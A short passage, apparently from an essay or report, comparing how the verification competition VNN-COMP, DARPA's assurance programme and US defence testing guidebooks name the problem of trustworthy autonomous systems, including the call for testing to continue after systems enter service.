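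The organisers saw little need for DARPA's phrase. VNN-COMP's website places the contest within "safe", "responsible" and "trustworthy" AI. But DARPA's portal for the programme lists *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, the 2019 results of the contest on moving systems, so DARPA considered that work relevant to the programme.

The Pentagon itself also has other names for the problem. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Trends* describes recent US defence guidebooks on testing AI and uses the term "trusted autonomy" throughout. The guidance calls for testing to continue after a system enters service, which is a large part of what DARPA meant by continual assurance. Most of the people quoted sell autonomous systems and have reason to praise the new rules, but they expect to need evidence from such testing to win contracts.
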